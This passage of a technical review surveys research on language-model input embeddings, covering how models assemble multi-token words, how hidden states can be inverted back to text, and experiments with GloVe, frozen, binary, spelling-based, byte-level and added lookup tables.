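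Feucht and colleagues then used the drop to detect which sequences the model treats as units. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method detected about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 45 percent were split words or names, but the method found under 2 percent of the split words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5 percent of the detected sequences were split words or names. Although the drop is clear on average, it does not reliably show whether the model treats a particular word as a unit.

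### Where the assembly happens

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the start of this process in the second layer of Llama-2-7B. They took words that have their own token, split them into pieces, and measured success by the cosine similarity between the last piece and the unsplit word near the end of the network. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48.

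They then copied single components from a successful run into a failed one. When the two words shared their last piece, as "poor" and "error" do, copying the second layer's attention output at "or" moved the result 53 percent of the way toward the successful word. When the words shared their first piece, as in "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od", copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the feed-forward output moved the result 53 percent of the way. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

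Kaplan and colleagues described the second step as looking up a stored word. Busigin and Pinter disagree, because the result worsened smoothly as they gradually weakened the feed-forward output. This is weak evidence against a lookup, since adding half of a stored vector should also have a partial effect.

The two steps appeared in all twelve models tested. Models that encode position by rotation completed them within 1 to 5 layers, and models with learned position vectors took 5 to 10. The way a word is split into tokens also affects the prediction. After "ad" plus "vanced", Llama-2-7B predicted continuations such as "technology", but after "advance" plus "d" it predicted "raft", as though "d" had begun a new word.

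Later layers depend less on the word a model assembles from characters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave models text one character at a time and removed the recovered word's direction from their hidden states. Performance dropped when the removal started in early layers but hardly changed when it started in later ones.

An assembled word can also become a fixed vector again. Kaplan and colleagues converted the hidden states of assembled words into new rows for Llama-2-7B's two tables, then did a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token was 53.2 percent, compared with 53.5 percent before the change. Using the average of the pieces' rows instead reduced accuracy to 21.1 percent. So a static table can hold the meaning of these words,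 but it cannot list every word and name in advance, or produce a missing one by simply averaging its pieces.

### What remains of the input row

In their study of RoBERTa's input embedding table, Grindrod and Grindrod asked how far a word's static vector determines its contextual one. The two can differ greatly even though the last hidden state is the sum of the token's input row, any position vector, and the layers' updates. If the row is (1, 0) and the other terms add up to (−0.8, 3.2), the result is (0.2, 3.2), whose cosine similarity with the row is only 0.06.

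A token's embedding row still affects later layers. Kozlowski and colleagues changed a model's answers by moving the row for "winter", and a badly trained row can leave a model unable to repeat that row's token. But the token's identity gets harder to read from the hidden state. On ordinary text, Feucht's probes for the current token became gradually less accurate across layers, while probes for the next token became more accurate.

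A linear probe may fail to find information that a hidden state still contains. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, for models like GPT that read from left to right, two different prompts almost never produce the same last hidden state. Each step of the computation is a smooth function of the weights, so two prompts can produce the same state only for a vanishingly small set of weights. Random starting values followed by ordinary training land in that set with probability zero. One exception is a model in which two tokens have the same input embedding.

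Nikolaou and colleagues measured how different the hidden states are, since the theorem does not establish this. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Both distances are far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

They also recovered the text with a program, SIPIT, that needs the hidden state of every token at one layer. Starting with the first token, it runs the model on candidates from the vocabulary, keeps the one that reproduces the observed hidden state, and moves on to the next token. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token from compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where it tried only about 0.2 percent of the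 vocabulary per token.

SIPIT recovers the input row by rerunning the model with each candidate row until the result matches the later vector, so it needs the weights as well as the hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which starts from GPT-2's last layer, likewise treats efficient computation as the hard part, since the theorem already guarantees a single right answer. Feucht's "erasure" therefore means that a linear probe can no longer identify the tokens. The hidden states still determine them, which matters more for privacy. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits a user's hidden states is in effect handling the user's text.

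## Does a language model need a learned table of word vectors at all?

Inspecting a trained table doesn't show how much the model needs it, so researchers have replaced the table and retrained the model. They have tried GloVe vectors, fixed codes, vectors computed from a token's spelling, and models that read raw bytes. Others have instead added more tables inside the model.

### Starting from GloVe

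*On Initializing Transformers with Pre-trained Embeddings* (Kim, Balasubramanian and Kang, 2024) tested whether a small transformer does better when its table of word vectors starts from GloVe instead of the usual random values. On Multi30k, a set of image captions to translate from German into English, the model that started from random values scored 37.3 BLEU and the one that started from GloVe scored 34.1, although both could keep adjusting their tables during training. BLEU measures how much wording a translation shares with a human one, up to a maximum of 100. GloVe also did worse on the other three tasks.

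Kim and colleagues trace this to the size of the vectors' coordinates. GloVe's had a standard deviation of 0.37, and the random ones 0.02. Their transformer multiplies each token vector by about 17 (the square root of 300, the number of coordinates) and then adds a position vector whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.67. The multiplication raises GloVe's standard deviation to about 6.4, so adding the position vector changes little and the model has trouble distinguishing word order. The random vectors' standard deviation rises only to about 0.3, so the position vector has a clear effect.

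The repair shifts and shrinks every number in the table:

new value = (old value − 0.05) × 0.02 / 0.37

Here 0.05 is the average of all GloVe's numbers, so a coordinate of 0.79 becomes 0.04. Words that were close together stay close, because everything shrinks by the same factor. The score on Multi30k rose to 38.7, above the result from a random start. Rescaled GloVe also beat the random start on the other tasks, but on a larger translation set it led by only 0.1 points, much less than the variation between runs.

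In another test, they froze the table and switched the position vectors on and off:

| Frozen table | BLEU without position vectors | BLEU with position vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| GloVe | 31.2 | 33.9 |
| GloVe, rescaled | 31.2 | 36.4 |

Without position vectors, the GloVe table beats a random one, so its arrangement of words is useful. Adding position vectors helps the random table by 6.3 points and the original GloVe table by only 2.7. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether the lost position signal or the large values themselves did more damage.

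After position vectors were added, the smaller, rescaled GloVe vectors solved only 13 percent of a set of analogy questions, while the original vectors still solved 87 percent. Models with rotary position encoding should avoid this problem because they don't add position vectors to word vectors, but Kim and colleagues tested only the older design, which does.

A pretrained table might also help just because its numbers have a convenient spread, regardless of which word gets which vector. To check this, Kim and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of tables taken from BERT and from T5, another Google transformer. Shuffling keeps all the numbers but gives each word a vector unrelated to its meaning. The shuffled tables did worse than the originals on every task. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's original table gave 66.3 percent accuracy, the shuffled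 table 61.0 and a random table 60.9, so almost all of the benefit on this task came from giving each word its own vector. They did not run this control on GloVe, where the evidence that the matching matters is that the rescaled vectors did slightly better than random ones with the same mean and spread.

### Freezing the table

If training can't change the table, the layers above have to do all the learning. Kocmi and Bojar (2017), in *An Exploration of Word Embedding Initialization in Deep-Learning Tasks*, tested frozen tables in networks that predate the transformer. A recurrent language model reached a perplexity of 79 with frozen random rows and 60 with frozen word2vec rows. When training could change the rows, the best random start reached 56 and word2vec reached 54. Freezing mattered much less for part-of-speech tagging, where accuracy was 87.1 percent with frozen random rows and 87.9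 percent when training could adjust the same rows.

Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, ran a much larger version of this experiment on transformers. The vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. Fifteen binary digits can distinguish only 32,768 of them, so each token gets a fixed code of 16 digits, which is simply its number in the vocabulary written in binary. Token 37 is 1 + 4 + 32, and with the smallest digit first its code is

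1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0

The program writes each token's number as a 16-digit binary code, smallest digit first, and repeats the code 128 times to fill the model's input vector of 2,048 numbers. Token 37 is 1 + 4 + 32, so its code starts 1 0 1 0 0 1. Token 38 is 2 + 4 + 32, so its code starts 0 1 1 0 0 1. The two codes share two of their three 1s and have a cosine similarity of 0.67, just because the tokens are next to each other in the vocabulary list.

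The model can still learn from such inputs. Multiplying the vector for token 37 by a learned matrix gives the sum of three learned vectors, one for each 1 in the code. fastText also adds up vectors for pieces of a word, but words that share pieces are spelled alike, while tokens that share binary digits may have nothing in common. Changing the vector for one digit affects about half the vocabulary. The later layers also have to learn what each combination of digits means.

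Bochkov trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters, each on 100 billion predictions and each with an ordinary learned output table. In HellaSwag, a model chooses which of four endings best continues a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word. In PIQA, it chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work. All scores are percentages.

| Input | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | PIQA |
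|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.8 | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| Fixed code | 52.4 | 42.8 | 70.5 |
| Fixed code, digits recombined | 51.4 | 42.3 | 71.2 |
| Fixed code, one extra layer | 52.9 | 42.9 | 70.5 |
| Fixed code, rescaled | 53.3 | 44.5 | 71.5 |

The model with the learned table scores best on all three tests, but the fixed-code models clearly learned a great deal of language. The extra layer added back about two thirds of the 101 million parameters saved by removing the table, but did not close the gap. Rescaling helped more. A code with eight 1s produces an input vector of length 32, which rescaling reduces to 0.9, about the initial length of a learned row. As with GloVe, the size of the input numbers matters separately from their arrangement.

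The fixed codes didn't catch up with more training. Halfway through, the rescaled model was 4.3 points behind the learned table on HellaSwag and 1.5 behind on LAMBADA, and by the end it was 4.5 and 3.2 behind. Bochkov trained each configuration only once, so a one-point difference between two fixed-code models may be due to chance. The learned table's lead on HellaSwag is more convincing, because all four fixed-code models are at least 4.4 points behind it and within 2 points of each other.

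Bochkov's *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) gave the opposite ranking at a smaller scale, with models of about 500 million parameters trained on roughly 17 billion tokens. Across three runs per configuration, average perplexity was 2.44 with a learned table, 2.36 with fixed codes and 2.39 with recombined codes, whose runs used slightly less text. But repeated runs of the same configuration differed by almost 5 percent, and Bochkov says the results establish neither superiority nor equivalence. The learned table may need more text before it gives an advantage, since training updates each row only when its token appears.

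Fixed codes also save memory. The larger model's learned table takes 384 mebibytes at full precision, while the codes take 3. A model that uses one table for both input and output would save nothing, since it would still need that table for its predictions.

Zhong and Andreas did the reverse in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024). They left all the transformer layers at their random starting values and trained only the token table, the position vectors and the output table. On TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, the best of these models reached a perplexity of about 14, compared with about 4 for a fully trained model. The partly trained model wrote mostly grammatical sentences, but its stories rambled. With about 10 million trainable parameters in its tables, it did roughly as well as a fully trained model with 0.7 million in total, so parameters in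 the layers helped far more than parameters in the tables.

These experiments suggest that a language model benefits when its input table has similarity structure, that is, when it places related words near each other. Shuffling the vectors hurts performance, and a learned table beats arbitrary codes in the largest test. The layers above the table can make up for much, but not all, of the missing structure. A good table makes up for untrained layers only to a small extent.

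### Building the vector from spelling

A token's vector can also be computed from its letters, which is a middle option between a learned row and an arbitrary code. Shravan trained copies of the smallest GPT-2 with such vectors, keeping its usual tokenizer. The model learns one vector for each combination of a byte and its place in the token, up to the sixteenth place. An English letter is one byte, so the input vector for "run" is, apart from some rescaling, the sum of the vectors for "r in first place", "u in second place" and "n in third place". These learned vectors have 3.1 million parameters in total, less than a tenth as many as GPT-2's ordinary table.

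Before any training, the similarity of two tokens of the same length is the share of places in which their letters agree. "Separate" and the misspelling "seperate" agree in 7 of 8 places, a similarity of 0.88. The tokens "run" and " run", with a space in front, agree in none, because the space shifts every letter by one place. Trained tables, however, put those two tokens next to each other.

After 2.5 billion tokens of web text, the spelling-based models had an average validation loss of 3.295, which is 2.5 percent lower than the ordinary models' 3.378. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 27 instead of 29. Shravan trained three models of each kind from different random starts, and the spelling-based one had the lower loss at every checkpoint compared. The gap stopped growing before the halfway point of training.

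Some of the gain may come from using separate input and output tables rather than from spelling. The ordinary GPT-2 uses one table for both, which the spelling-based model could not do, so it had a separate output table and 3.1 million more parameters in total. Shravan did not train an ordinary model with separate tables, which would have settled this. The training text was also short, and in Bochkov's experiments the learned table did better only in the longer runs.

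Shravan also tested how the models handle typing errors, using 110 pairs of prompts that differed by one such error. The spelling-based model kept the same top prediction for 61 pairs and the ordinary model for 52. When "violets" became "voilets" in a line of verse about roses and violets, the ordinary model's next word changed from "green" to "red", while the spelling-based model chose "red" both times. The test used only one model of each kind, and a difference of nine pairs is small. A drawback of the spelling-based model is that unrelated words with similar spellings also start out with similar vectors. "Compute" and "commute" have a similarity of 0.86, almost the same as "separate" and its misspelling, so the layers have to use context to tell them apart. The spelling-based model also trained about 1 percent slower per step.

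### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A byte-level model drops the tokenizer. Its vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes, so its main input table has only 256 rows, but the input sequence becomes about four times as long. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests a design that brings back some table lookup by also learning vectors for short byte sequences and combining them with the single-byte vectors.

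Wang and colleagues compared byte and token models of up to 3 billion parameters. The byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of computation. A byte model runs its layers about four times as often on the same text, which seems to explain much of its advantage at equal size. Most of that gap closed when the token models passed each token through their layers four times. On CUTE, a test of spelling and word manipulation, the 3-billion-parameter byte model scored 99.9 percent and the token model 80.8.

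The byte models also learned to form their own units. When one of them copied a string of words without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words, and several later bytes attended to the same position. Similarly, when a word is split into several tokens, Llama-2 gathers its meaning at the last token.

*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) compares a byte model and a token model, each with about 350 million parameters, trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The byte model groups its input into blocks of four bytes. It needed 0.963 bits to predict each byte of new text, about 5 percent more than the token model's 0.916. The token model was also better at recalling facts (16.5 percent against 7.0), but after equal fine-tuning the byte model was better at manipulating characters (53.7 percent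 against 40.0).

The scoring method could reverse part of this result. On program code, the token model needed 0.600 bits per byte and the byte model 0.656. But when Maliyawala and Lisal scored the token model on passages longer than those in its training, it needed 0.843, which would have put the byte model ahead. They trained each model only once and used a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, much smaller than current ones.

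Such comparisons train both models from scratch, but the best token models benefit from years of work on data and training methods. *Bolmo* (2025) therefore converts existing token models into byte-level ones.

### Putting more tables inside the model

A lookup table can hold a huge number of parameters and require little computation, because each token uses only one row. *L³* (2026) points out that this is a form of sparsity, since most of the input table's parameters are unused for any given token. Mixture-of-experts models get the same benefit by storing many feed-forward networks in each layer and running only a few for each token.

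Cheng, Tian and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University combined the two in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). Their module, Engram, stores vectors for sequences of two and three tokens. It works as follows:

1. Engram merges written variants such as "Apple" and " apple", which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23 percent.
2. At the last word of "Princess of Wales", it takes "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". Eight fixed formulas turn each sequence into row numbers, and Engram joins the rows end to end. There are too many sequences for each to have its own row, but two sequences are unlikely to collide under all eight formulas.
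3. The model compares the result with its current hidden state h and computes a gate between 0 and 1:

   gate = σ(h·k / √d)

Here k is a key that a learned matrix computes from the stored vector, and d is the number of coordinates. The model normalizes both h and k before taking their dot product. If the number in brackets is 3, the gate is 0.95 and nearly all of the stored information gets through. If it is −3, the gate is 0.05.

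The stored vectors are static, like those of word2vec, and the gate controls whether the model uses them, depending on the context. They are meant to spare the layers some of the routine work of combining tokens into the meaning of a phrase. In an example that Cheng and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, a model's hidden state for "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents the country in the first two layers and Diana only by the sixth.

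The researchers trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters and the same computation per token. One was a pure mixture-of-experts model with 72 experts to choose from in each layer. The other had 55 and used the parameters saved for 5.7 billion parameters of Engram tables. With the tables, the score rose from 57.4 to 60.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 50.9 to 55.9 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Two tests of factual recall improved less, TriviaQA from 48.8 to 50.7 and PopQA from 19.2 to 19.4. The smaller gains in recall are odd for a module meant to store knowledge, but they make sense if the main benefit is that the layers have less assembly to do. The Engram model's hidden states at layer 5 most resembled the pure mixture-of-experts model's at about layer 12.

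However, tables cannot replace computation. In smaller experiments with a fixed budget, models did best when tables held 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are idle at any moment, and worse when the share was larger. When Cheng and colleagues inserted a single Engram module into a 12-layer model, it worked best at layer 2, where attention has already given the gate some context.

Google's Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 models use another kind of table, called per-layer embeddings. Each token has a separate small vector for every layer as well as its row in the input table. According to *STEM* (2026), the per-layer vectors in one Gemma 3n model have 256 numbers, while its feed-forward networks are 16,384 wide. STEM itself replaces part of the feed-forward network with a table. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) found this to be the most efficient way to add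 token information in its experiments.

*Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization* (2026) tested how much a trained Gemma model relies on these vectors by giving every token the same average vector within each layer. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 92.9 to 43.5 percent, and the score on a harder science test fell from 56.9 to 23.0 percent. The model clearly uses the token-specific information. But its layers were trained with that information, so the test does not show how well a model trained without it would do.

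*EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) comes closer to answering that. It describes a model that turns text, images and video into vectors for search, and compares versions fine-tuned with and without the per-layer table. The version without the table computes each layer's extra input from the token's ordinary vector. It scored slightly higher on text as well as on images and video, where a table of text tokens offers no direct help.

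Larger tables also bring back the problem behind " SolidGoldMagikarp". *Beyond N-gram* (2026) found that as lookup tables grow, training rarely or never reaches most of their rows, because a few tokens and sequences make up most of any text. The Engram results may show the same effect. Enlarging the tables from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters improved most scores but lowered the one on a programming test from 40.8 to 38.4, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the larger model needed more training.
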